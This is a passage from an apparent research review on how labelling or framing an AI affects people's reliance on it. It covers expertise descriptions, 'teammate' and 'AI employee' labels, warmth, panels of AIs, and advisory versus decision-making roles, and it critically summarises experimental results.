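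The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In Experiment 1, describing the source as an AI raised expert power by 3.0 points, and each extra point was associated with a 0.037 increase in the weight of advice. Multiplying the two gives 0.11, nearly all of the 0.12 gap between the AI and the human. Once the statistical model included expert power, the source had no detectable effect of its own. In Experiment 2, the same calculation accounted for 0.10 of a 0.13 gap.

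This fits the idea that people follow whichever source seems more competent, but does not prove it. Hou and Jung randomised the descriptions but not participants' beliefs about expertise, which they measured after participants had responded to the advice. Someone who had just moved halfway towards a suggestion might have rated its source as expert to justify the move. The descriptions also changed other ratings, such as how much useful information the source seemed to have. A stronger test would keep one AI's name and picture constant and vary only the evidence of its competence.

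*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports a similar ranking. Participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions and rated advice in the style of an online community as less knowledgeable than the AI's. However, the texts differed in style, so readers may have been responding to the writing.

People also compare an AI's competence with their own. In *Knowing About Knowing*, an experiment with 249 people on logical reasoning problems, participants who overestimated their performance relied less on the AI. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. But those who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately, perhaps because they had learned they were better at the task than they thought. An impressive description of an AI may therefore have little effect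 on a finance officer who is confident in their own budgeting.

### Describing the algorithm as the usual method

A description can also present an AI as the normal way of doing a job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested the effect of this framing in two studies with 1,199 people in total. They suspected that people judge an algorithm's mistakes harshly in part because they see the algorithm as replacing an established human method.

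In the first study, 594 participants read about a college that used either a human admissions officer or an algorithm to assess applications. The text said that the college had used this method for ten years, that about 85% of colleges did the same, and that colleges depended on it to keep admissions running. Participants then read about a test in which the officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30 students who later failed to graduate. The second study, with 605 participants, used the same design, but the human or algorithm checked loudspeakers at a factory and missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

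Participants rated how serious and concerning the mistake was on a scale from 1 to 6, and recommended either humans or algorithms for the next five years. The table gives the average seriousness rating and the share of participants who recommended the method that had made the mistake.

| Usual method | Who made the mistake | Seriousness: admissions | Seriousness: loudspeakers | Recommended: admissions | Recommended: loudspeakers |
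|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.23 | 4.68 | 55% | 48% |
| Human | Algorithm | 5.01 | 5.36 | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithm | Human | 4.60 | 4.93 | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 4.91 | 5.16 | 19% | 31% |

When humans were the usual method, people were far more willing to recommend a human than an algorithm after a mistake. Describing the algorithm as the usual method removed this difference for admissions and reversed it for loudspeakers. But people still rated the algorithm's mistakes as somewhat more serious than the human's.

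As in Hou and Jung's third experiment, much of the change was in how people judged the human. Calling the algorithm conventional raised the share who recommended it after a mistake by 9 percentage points for admissions and 25 for loudspeakers, but lowered the share who recommended humans after a mistake by 37 and 41 points. The label made the algorithm's mistakes seem only 0.1 to 0.2 points less serious, while the human's seemed about 0.25 to 0.4 points more serious.

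Participants may also have had good reasons for favouring the usual method. A method that 85% of colleges have chosen probably works reasonably well, and replacing a system they depend on could be expensive. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The description may therefore have worked partly as another sign of competence, which would fit Hou and Jung's explanation.

Nobody in these studies received advice, so the results only show which method people would choose for an organisation. If a town tells its finance officer that most towns use AI for their budgets, the officer might be less likely to abandon the system after a mistake. The studies did not test whether the officer would also adjust their own estimate for playground repairs toward the system's figure of $60,000.

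### Beliefs about motives and ability

Researchers have also described the same AI in different ways without comparing it with a human. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, each participant read that the chatbot cared about them, had no motives, or was manipulative. Half of each group used a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3, and half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

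According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people in the "caring" group believed the description they had read, compared with 79% in the neutral group and 44% in the "manipulative" group. The "caring" group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice higher. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so a description may work better when the system's behaviour makes it plausible.

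The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared about them wrote more positively, which made its replies more positive, and the difference grew as they talked. When an experiment describes one chatbot in several ways and lets people talk with it freely, any difference in influence could therefore come from what people believe about the chatbot or from its altered replies. Hou and Jung's experiments avoided this problem because the computer generated suggestions by the same rule whatever the description.

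Promising too much can also backfire. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had people plan a trip with what they thought was a chatbot. Customer-support workers actually typed the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the chatbot to each participant. Some participants read that it was modelled on a competent figure, such as a "trained professional travel assistant", and others on a less competent one, such as a "toddler".

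After using the chatbot, people who had expected little were more willing to keep using it (4.25 out of 5) than those who had expected a lot (3.42). Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to people judging a system by how its performance compares with their expectations. Usability ratings rose after use in both groups, from 2.41 to 4.02 with metaphors that suggested less competence and from 3.10 to 3.58 with those that suggested more, so the chatbot exceeded even the high expectations. In a further study, however, people were more interested in trying the chatbot when its metaphor suggested competence. A modest description might therefore please users but discourage others from trying the system.

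A more recent study with real language models, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), did not find this reversal. In it, 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models. A page introduced the model under its own name or the name of a stronger or weaker model from the same family, with capability scores to match the name. Before using the model, people who saw a stronger model's name rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who saw a weaker model's name rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present.

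The size of the mismatch between described and actual ability may explain why the two studies differ. A skilled human presented as a toddler will exceed expectations almost immediately, whereas someone writing a sales message may not notice whether they are using GPT-4 or GPT-5.

### Beliefs change more easily than behaviour

Morabito and colleagues also scored the work that people produced with the models. Its quality rose with the model's actual ability, but the description had no detectable effect on it. When people made up humorous acronyms, those who thought they had a stronger model submitted answers closer to the model's wording (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 means identical). This may reflect greater reliance, but some of the difference could come from the models themselves, because the two groups did not use equally good ones. The strongest models could not be described as better than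 they were, nor the weakest as worse, so two-thirds of the people with an inflated description had the weakest models, and two-thirds of those with an unflattering one had the strongest.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested beliefs and reliance more directly. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group saw no video. In the first study, with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to attribute more mental capacities, such as having intentions, to language models. The effect appeared again nine months later in a study with 604 people, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta.

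The videos made no detectable difference to how often people gave Theta's answer, which ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups. The study did not record people's answers before they saw Theta's, so some may have agreed with Theta without relying on it. But Chen and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer unaided, and random assignment should have spread prior opinions evenly across the groups.

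The machine video did have a narrower effect. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, and people who saw that video followed these answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants. They seem to have become more alert to contradictions. This would not necessarily have made them more accurate, because contradictory answers were, by design, correct as often as consistent ones.

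Studies that falsely told participants a product used AI have found a similar gap between expectations and results. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people expected to do better at a word puzzle because they wrongly thought the system was adapting to them. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected a computer mouse to work better when they thought it had AI support, but they did not perform better or rate their own performance higher.

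One result on advice is too imprecise to answer this question. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that withheld advice when it was unsure. Participants read that any advice it gave was high-confidence and valuable. Before the system had withheld anything, experts who had read this accepted its advice 3.9 percentage points more often than a control group. The reported p-value of 0.784 implies a margin of error of roughly ±28 points, so the description could have had a large effect in either direction.

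Descriptions of competence may matter most when people have little else to judge an AI by. Hou and Jung's participants saw only a number for a question they found hard. Chen and colleagues' participants read an explanation of about 100 words, and Morabito and colleagues' participants could see what the model produced. No experiment here varied both an AI's description and how much of its reasoning or work people could see, so this remains a hypothesis.

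Suppose Hou and Jung's averages applied to the playground budget, and a finance officer who started at $40,000 saw a suggestion of $60,000. The officer would settle on $52,200 if the suggestion came from an AI that had outscored most people, and on $50,200 if it came from an algorithm that combined other people's answers. Describing a human source as a group of experts instead of an online worker would make a larger difference, raising the final figure from $48,200 to $53,800.

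## What happens when an AI is presented as a colleague or companion?

Labels such as "teammate", "employee" and "companion" describe how people are supposed to relate to an AI more than how competent it is. These labels could affect how much people like the AI, how far they follow it and how carefully they check its work. In experiments, an increase in one of these doesn't reliably come with an increase in the others. Calling an AI a "teammate" makes people see it as having more of a mind but doesn't make them keener to use it, and a friendly manner can make an AI less persuasive. Most worryingly, some managers missed more errors in documents when they thought an "AI employee" had written them, although this evidence comes from a small part of one experiment.

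In 1996, Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon reported that people became more open to a computer's suggestions when they believed their results depended on it. Sharing a team name with the computer did not have this effect on its own. The experiment belongs to a line of research called "computers are social actors", which found that people apply social rules to machines without thinking about it.

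### Does a "teammate" label make people accept an AI?

Three studies published in *Human Factors* in 2026 examined this question in terms of perceived mind, or how much people attribute mental states to something. Its two parts are agency (the capacity to plan and pursue goals) and conscious experience (the capacity to feel).

The first study surveyed 751 employees in the United States who used AI at least once a week. They rated how much they saw one AI system they worked with as a tool, a support and a teammate. People who saw the AI more as a teammate attributed more of a mind to it and were more accepting of it. But a survey cannot show which came first, and people may come to see an AI as a teammate because it has already proved useful.

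In the other two studies, researchers assigned the label. In one, 485 students read about a human or an AI joining their team, described as either a "teammate" or a "support". They rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The label had no detectable effect on how much conscious experience they attributed to the AI, or on how they saw a human newcomer. It may have had little effect for humans because students already credited them with far more of a mind.

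In the last study, researchers told 505 students that an AI was joining their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate". Students attributed more agency and conscious experience to the "teammate", and those who perceived more agency expected the AI to be more useful and easier to deal with. However, once the researchers controlled for perceived mind, the "teammate" label was associated with lower acceptance.

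| Measure of acceptance | Effect of "teammate" through perceived agency | Remaining effect of "teammate" |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

The last column compares students who perceived the same amount of mind in the AI but had read different labels. The researchers suggest that "teammate" may also have prompted other reactions, such as feeling that the AI threatened people's jobs. On two of the three measures, the groups differed reliably only after the analysis accounted for perceived mind, so the positive and negative effects may have roughly cancelled out.

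The method could also explain part of the negative effects. As in Hou and Jung's experiments, the researchers randomised the label but not the beliefs that followed from it. Students who saw a lot of agency in a "tool" may already have been AI enthusiasts, whereas those who saw the same amount in a "teammate" may just have believed the label. Comparing these students would make "teammate" look worse even if the label discouraged nobody. The negative effects also did not appear consistently across the three studies.

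These students never used the AI, so the results concern only what they expected and intended. If the town renamed its budgeting system "your AI teammate", the finance officer might see it as more capable of planning but be no more willing to use it.

### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources or finance and observed their behaviour directly. In a first survey, 31% said their organisation's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation chart, a diagram that shows who does what and who reports to whom.

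About a week later, 857 of these people took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budget documents. The documents were the same whichever of three introductions a manager had read:

- The manager had used an AI tool to draft them.
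- "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.
- "Alex", a human employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.

The introductions differed in more than the label. Managers in the first group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The tool's drafts were also in a sense the manager's own work, while ALEX-3's were a subordinate's. Any effect could come from the word "employee", the six months of service or the change in authorship. Because ALEX-3 reported to the manager, the experiment tested an AI subordinate, not a peer. The manager had the final say in every version.

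The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged passages that contain errors, and recall, the share of all errors that the manager flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of budget documents contains 20 errors, and the finance officer flags ten passages, seven of which are real errors. Precision is 7/10 = 0.70, recall is 7/20 = 0.35, and F1 is about 0.47. F1 would be low if the officer flagged every line, which gives perfect recall but very low precision, or only one obvious error, which gives perfect precision but very low recall.

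Across all the managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was about 0.48 with either AI label. Wiles and colleagues then split the managers by whether their companies listed AI agents on an organisation chart. They expected the label to matter more to managers whose companies did, because "AI employees" were already a reality for them.

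| Outcome | Average with "AI tool", companies with AI on the chart | Effect of "AI employee", same companies | Effect of "AI employee", other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.015 |
| Share asking for another review when it could cost them | 0.50 | +0.221 | −0.031 |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | +8.4 points | +1.7 points |

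In the first group, recall fell from 0.37 to about 0.30, so a manager would catch about six of 20 planted errors instead of seven.

For most managers, then, the label changed how they felt about AI employees without changing how well they checked. Across the whole sample, it raised the share who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to 69%. It did not raise the share interested in adopting AI, which was already close to 90%. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, make this point to business leaders who hope that humanising AI will speed up its adoption.

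### How reliable is the result?

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so a difference between labels within a group of companies is fair evidence that the label caused it. But the group that showed the effect was small. Wiles and colleagues do not give its size in the experiment. If it made up 23% of participants, as in the survey, only about 60 of its managers saw each label, and fewer had an F1 score, because 100 of the 813 participants did not produce one.

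The key statistic is the interaction, the difference between the label's effects in the two kinds of company. For F1 it is −0.069 − 0.015 = −0.084, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to −0.01, so the true difference could be twice as large as the estimate or close to zero. The evidence for the extra review requests is stronger, with an interaction of 0.25 and an interval of about 0.08 to 0.42.

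The paper's charts make the results look somewhat more certain than this because they show 90% confidence intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the usual 95% ones. A 90% interval can exclude zero even when the result is not significant at the conventional 5% level. This is true of the interactions for responsibility, which are significant only at the 10% level.

The 7-point fall in F1 may also overstate the gap between the two AI labels. To make the estimate more precise, the researchers assumed in their statistical model that the two kinds of company differed by the same amount whether managers thought they were checking a tool's work or a human's. But in companies with AI on the chart, managers scored an estimated 5 points higher when they thought a human had written the documents, so combining the tool and human groups raises the baseline that the AI employee is compared against.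 The published figures imply an average F1 of about 0.40 for the AI employee in these companies and 0.44 for the tool, a gap of about 4 points. This rough calculation leaves out the model's adjustments for how well managers had reviewed an earlier document, which could make the gap larger or smaller.

It is also unclear whether the researchers always intended to divide managers this way. The experiment in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) was registered in advance with five types of outcome, but the public entry does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. The more outcomes and subgroups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find a significant result by chance. But there is a clear reason to expect the label to matter more where AI employees already exist, and several outcomes changed in the same group.

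Even if the difference between companies is real, the organisation chart may not have caused it. Companies that listed AI agents on the chart were larger, more often in technology, and more likely to have bosses who encouraged AI use. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, the technology industry or a manager's daily AI use could produce the same pattern, and none did. They did not report the same check for seniority, although 43% of participants from companies that listed AI agents were in the lowest of the three management ranks, compared with 30% of those from other companies.

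Most of these qualifications disappeared as the result spread. The paper's figure of 16% fewer errors caught comes from dividing the fall in F1 by the average F1 for the tool (0.069 / 0.44). BCG, the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, instead gives 18% in its summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, and in *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), without explaining the number in either. The 18% may refer to recall, which fell by about 19% (0.071 / 0.37) and is closer to what most people would understand by "fewer errors".

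The drop applies only to managers whose organisations already had AI employees, and leaving this out matters much more than the difference between 16% and 18%. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, gives the 16% figure and identifies the subgroup. Both BCG summaries report the drop as if it applied to all of the more than 1,200 managers in the study. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also leaves out the subgroup and reports that the label made participants more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how companies would use AI. However, the experiment found no effect on job worries, and the result about trust came from correlations in the earlier survey.

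### Who is responsible for the mistakes?

Wiles and colleagues think that calling the AI an employee makes its draft feel like somebody else's work, whereas managers would see a draft made with a tool as their own, as they would a spreadsheet. People check more carefully when they expect others to judge them for the result. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles suggests that a person who started calling a spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. Krass describes a real organisation that named its AI agent Kevin, where people responded to errors by asking why Kevin had made them.

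Managers can train, warn or reassign a human employee who makes mistakes, but they cannot hold an AI to account in this way, so nobody bears any responsibility they assign to it. The researchers call this an "accountability wedge".

The experiment does not show that shifting responsibility caused the poorer reviews. Managers divided up the responsibility after they had finished reviewing, and those who had checked carelessly may have preferred to blame ALEX-3. An F1 score also cannot show whether managers missed errors because they checked less closely or because they noticed something odd but relied on the AI's judgment.

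The requests for further review can also be interpreted in more than one way. When asking for another review carried no penalty, almost everyone asked. The researchers then tied rewards to the choice. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers with an "AI employee" may have made their extra requests to pass the work on. Wiles takes this view in HCAMag, describing the attitude as "it's already not my job".

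But most managers had caught fewer than half the errors, so asking for another review was usually the right choice. In companies with AI on the org chart, the "AI employee" label raised by about 17 percentage points the share of managers whose choice about asking matched their actual performance. The label made these managers worse at reviewing but better at choosing when to ask for help. A company would have more reviewing to do, but whether it ended up with more errors would depend on the second reviewer, whom the experiment didn't include.

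Suppose the finance officer thinks of the playground budget as ALEX-3's work, misses a wrong figure in it, and sends it to a colleague. If the colleague reads it carefully, the town loses an hour, but if the colleague assumes the officer has already checked the figures, the mistake goes through with both people's approval.

### Agreement among several AIs

Workplaces can also present a person with several AIs at once. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants went along with a unanimous group of people who gave an obviously wrong answer on 37% of trials. Some conformed because they thought the group must know better, and others because they did not want to stand out. A panel of AIs could plausibly influence people in the first way, but the second requires people to care what the AIs think of them.

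*More Isn't Always Better* tested panels of one, three and five AIs with 260 people in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. The experiment followed the judge-advisor sequence. The AIs were each right 70% of the time, but they often disagreed with each other.

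Adding more AIs did not consistently make people rely on them more. In two of the three tasks, answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but using five did not improve accuracy further. Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect than its size. The table shows the averages for panels of three.

| Prediction | Switched to the majority's answer: all three agreed | Switched: one dissented | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept: one dissented |
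|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When a single AI on the panel dissented, people switched answers about half as often. They were much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also less likely to accept correct advice. On the income task, people who started out wrong switched to the correct answer 90% of the time when the panel unanimously gave it, but only 46% of the time when one AI disagreed with a correct majority.

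Participants had some reason to follow a unanimous panel more readily, because the AIs were right more often when they all agreed. Agreement also depended on the case rather than being randomly assigned, so unanimous cases may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty. Participants reported little social pressure, rating how pushy the AI felt between 1.1 and 1.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 6. Some wrote that repeated similar opinions had felt pressuring, but most of the effect could come from people treating agreement as evidence.

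A further 88 people saw three AIs presented in a more human-like way. This made the AIs seem more useful and more like agents in some tasks, but on average it did not increase conformity. Three AIs that agree can therefore sway people whether or not they resemble colleagues. If three AI teammates in the town's chat all endorse $60,000 for playground repairs, the officer should mainly consider how independent they are. Three copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

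### Warmth and personal references

A companion differs from a colleague mainly in being friendly and having some information about the person it is talking to. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested both features on a decision much like the finance officer's. They asked 407 people in Britain to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

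The assistant ran on GPT-5.4 and had the same arguments available in every version. The warm versions praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The personalised versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Some participants talked to an assistant with both features, and others to one with neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive, meaning that it lowered confidence in the experts the most. The loss of confidence was 7.2 points smaller when the assistant was only made warmer, and 7.1 points smaller when it only made personal references. An assistant with both features was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, which is not a reliable difference and is well short of the roughly 14 points expected if the two effects had added up.

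Yazan and colleagues suggest several explanations. Praise and personal references may have made participants suspect that the assistant was trying to win them over, and emojis may have made it seem less competent. Analogies about a person's hobby add words that have nothing to do with flood barriers. Personal references may have seemed out of place from an assistant with a neutral tone but natural from a friendly one, which would explain why the combination did better than either feature alone.

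The study did not test these explanations, and the separate effects of warmth and personal references are uncertain. Both effects were smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, and neither remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. That adjustment may have removed part of the real effect, because warmth and personal references changed both. The combined result is more reliable because it remained significant after the adjustment.

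Unlike their confidence, people's decisions did not detectably depend on warmth or personal references. In all four versions, between 54% and 60% of participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. A difference of a few points in confidence may be too small to turn an approval into a rejection. The experiment had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, so it cannot show how much of the switching happened because the arguments came from an AI.

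Neither feature measurably changed how much participants trusted the assistant. Among participants with similar emotional trust in the assistant, those who thought it more competent lost more confidence in the experts, while greater emotional trust was linked to a smaller loss of confidence when perceived competence was equal. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so these links may not be causal, but they fit the earlier evidence that people follow an adviser largely because of its perceived expertise.

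Chen and colleagues' companion video did not make people follow an AI more often, and neither did warmth and personal references in this experiment. Both experiments tested people's reactions to an AI they had just met, so they provide little evidence about a companion that someone has confided in for months and whose approval they may not want to lose.

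## Do people defer more when an AI recommends, drafts or decides?

Changing what an AI does, or who has the final say, changes the person's work, while changing only the AI's label may not. For example, a finance officer who receives inspection reports on the town's playgrounds has to work out a repair budget, but one who receives a finished budget line only has to check whether anything is wrong with it.

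People accept an AI's answer more often when it recommends one than when it offers analysis or objections, and they are less willing to let an AI act for them than to consult it. But none of the experiments below tested the same output across the full range of roles, from supplying facts to making decisions. Much of the evidence about systems that people can overrule comes from reports on police forces and public agencies, and these reports rarely show what staff would have decided without the system.

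### What changes as the AI does more

The table lists six arrangements in order of how much the officer hands over to the AI. In each, the AI has the same inspection reports and favours spending $60,000.

| The AI supplies | What the officer sees | What the officer has to do | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Inspection results from four sites | Work out what they imply and choose a figure | The line stays blank |
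| Analysis | Reasons for and against $40,000 and $60,000 | Weigh the reasons and choose | The line stays blank |
| An objection | Reasons why the officer's own $40,000 may be too low | Defend the figure or revise it | $40,000 stands |
| A recommendation | "$60,000", with reasons | Accept, adjust or reject it | The line stays blank |
| A draft | A completed budget page containing $60,000 | Check the page and submit it | The page goes nowhere |
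| An action with a veto | A notice that $60,000 takes effect on Friday | Spot a problem in time and step in | $60,000 takes effect |

In the first three arrangements, the officer has to form a view. In those from the recommendation onwards, the officer can start from $60,000 and look for a reason to reject it, which makes some mistakes harder to find. If the AI has left out a fifth site with broken swings, an officer who adds up the sites from a list will probably notice, but one who reads a tidy page about four sites may not.

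When the AI decides, the default also changes, because its choices take effect unless a person changes them. Suppose the AI sets 100 budget lines, and an officer who studied them all would change 20. The officer has time to study only 30. If those 30 are typical, the officer changes six lines and the other 94 take effect, including 14 that the officer would have changed. The AI has not persuaded the officer about those 14 lines, and weight of advice can't measure its influence on them because the officer never made a first or second estimate.

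Effort probably also favors accepting a draft, since approving it takes a click and rejecting it means working out another figure and perhaps defending it to a manager. Responsibility could reduce deference or increase it. An officer who has to sign for the budget has a reason to check it, but one who regards it as the system's work may check less, as some managers seem to have done with the "AI employee" ALEX-3. None of the experiments below varied the default or the effort on its own, so the size of each effect is unknown.

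Real systems vary more than the table shows. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and identified 17 recurring patterns of interaction. The patterns raise different questions about who controls the decision, how the person and the model rank in a hierarchy, and whether the person has to think before seeing the model's answer. In tests on clinical cases, the choice of pattern could change the model's own output. An experimenter who gives a live model a new role may therefore change both its advice and how people see that advice.

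### Recommending, analysing and objecting

People say they want less guidance from an AI than from a person. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* reports that Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov asked people about advice on health and money. People preferred an AI to only set out the options, but a human expert to add a recommendation. Wiesenfeld and Nov point out that many people nonetheless use AI systems that make decisions for them.

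*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an assistant that made recommendations with one that commented on reasoning the person had already written down. In interviews with people who had tried both, 11 preferred the recommendations and 10 preferred the comments. The researchers concluded that specific suggestions are easier to act on but leave less room for people's own reasoning.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, measured what people did. They had 140 participants sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. The AI was a text classifier that could only highlight words, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot that argues in full sentences. Participants answered alone, saw the classifier's help and answered again. The help took one of three forms:

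- The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyser highlighted words for and against every category and marked the two likeliest.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's answer and marked one alternative. It did this even when the classifier agreed with the participant.

Some participants had a classifier that was right on 90% of the items and others had one that was right on 65%, and the screen showed them which one they had. People working alone were right about 80% of the time.

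With either classifier, participants switched to its answer most often when it acted as a recommender. This helped when the classifier was the more accurate one, and the recommender group then made more correct final decisions than the other two groups. With the less accurate classifier, the analyser group did best, although its lead over the recommender group could be due to chance. The devil's advocate role led people to miss more of the classifier's correct answers, and they were reluctant to keep using a classifier in that role however accurate it was.

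When participants disagreed with the classifier, the devil's advocate would normally have marked the classifier's own preferred answer as the alternative. Both the recommender and the devil's advocate therefore pointed to that answer, but people chose it more often when the classifier recommended it. The highlighted words also differed, so the framing may not explain the whole gap.

The findings on over-reliance are weaker. Ma and colleagues used the traditional measure, which leaves out first answers, so even a wrong answer that differed from the classifier's counted as over-reliance. The better classifier was wrong on only two of the 20 news items, so each participant's score for over-reliance on it depended on those two. The worse classifier was wrong on seven, and participants made fewer errors on those seven when it analysed or objected than when it recommended.

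### Adviser, peer and decision-maker

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Li and colleagues who wrote the review *From Tools to Agents*, compared these three roles directly in *As Confidence Aligns*. Their 270 participants used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Everyone made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of 80%.

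On each question participants gave their own prediction and their confidence in it, and then saw the AI's. What happened next depended on its role:

- With an adviser, the participant gave a second answer, which was final.
- With a peer, the computer adopted whichever prediction came with more confidence.
- With a decision-maker, the AI's prediction became final and the participant could only watch.

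People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer afterwards. The AI's role made no detectable difference (p = 0.599), but that p-value compares the roles across all three stages, including the one before participants worked with the AI. A better test is whether confidence moved by different amounts in different roles. The researchers report that this was not significant either, but give no figure.

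The result does not show that people defer equally to an adviser, a peer and a decision-maker. Participants stated their confidence on each question before seeing the AI's prediction, so the measure reflects what they had picked up from earlier questions. The rules largely determined how often the final decision followed the AI. It always followed the AI when the AI was the decision-maker, and it followed an AI peer whenever the AI was more confident.

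In Li and colleagues' study, only people with an AI adviser could choose whether to follow the AI. The published percentages imply that when they initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer at least 62% of the time. The decision-maker group had no veto because the researchers thought that a person who overrules an AI is doing much the same as a person with an adviser. That may be true, but it leaves open how often people would use a veto.

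The experiment does show that the same change in confidence can have different consequences depending on the AI's role. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own, and most were overconfident but less confident than the AI. As their confidence rose towards the AI's, it moved further from their accuracy. This doesn't affect the outcome when the AI is the decision-maker, but it can when the AI is a peer, because an officer who now claims to be 82% sure will overrule an AI that is 80% sure, despite being no more accurate than before. In the peer group, people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy also tended to make less accurate joint decisions.

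### Willingness to hand over a decision

An AI can make decisions only if someone lets it. *Why are we averse towards algorithms?*, a review by Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), distinguishes advisory algorithms, which make recommendations to a person who decides, from performative algorithms, which carry out the task themselves. In the playground example, an AI that recommends $60,000 is advisory and one that enters $60,000 in the budget is performative, even if the officer can still reverse it. The review *From Tools to Agents* made a similar distinction and found less acceptance of AIs that carry out decisions, but the comparison was between different studies.

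In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people first read three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. For each of six new tasks, such as dividing up a charity donation, screening job candidates and making an apology, they then chose which chatbot, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. They also read five messages from friends and decided whether to write each reply themselves or have a chatbot draft one that they could edit.

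Participants declined to use any chatbot in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about acting. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the 26-point gap between them, with a margin of error of about six points, is a fair comparison. The drafting figure is harder to interpret because drafting involved different tasks, such as replying to a friend rather than screening candidates. People whose questionnaire answers showed stronger value priorities were also more likely to refuse a consultation or a draft, but not reliably more likely to refuse an action.

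The study also asked whether people want a different chatbot when it has more power. For advice on the eight dilemmas, they most often chose the one that used their own values to argue for the option those values seemed to oppose (40% of choices). When they picked a chatbot for new tasks, they shifted towards one that shared both their values and their favoured option. The researchers link this shift to the AI's greater autonomy. But the shift had already appeared when people chose a chatbot to consult, and the preference for the agreeing chatbot was smallest when they chose one to act. A simpler explanation is that people could see the chatbots' replies for the dilemmas but not for the new tasks.

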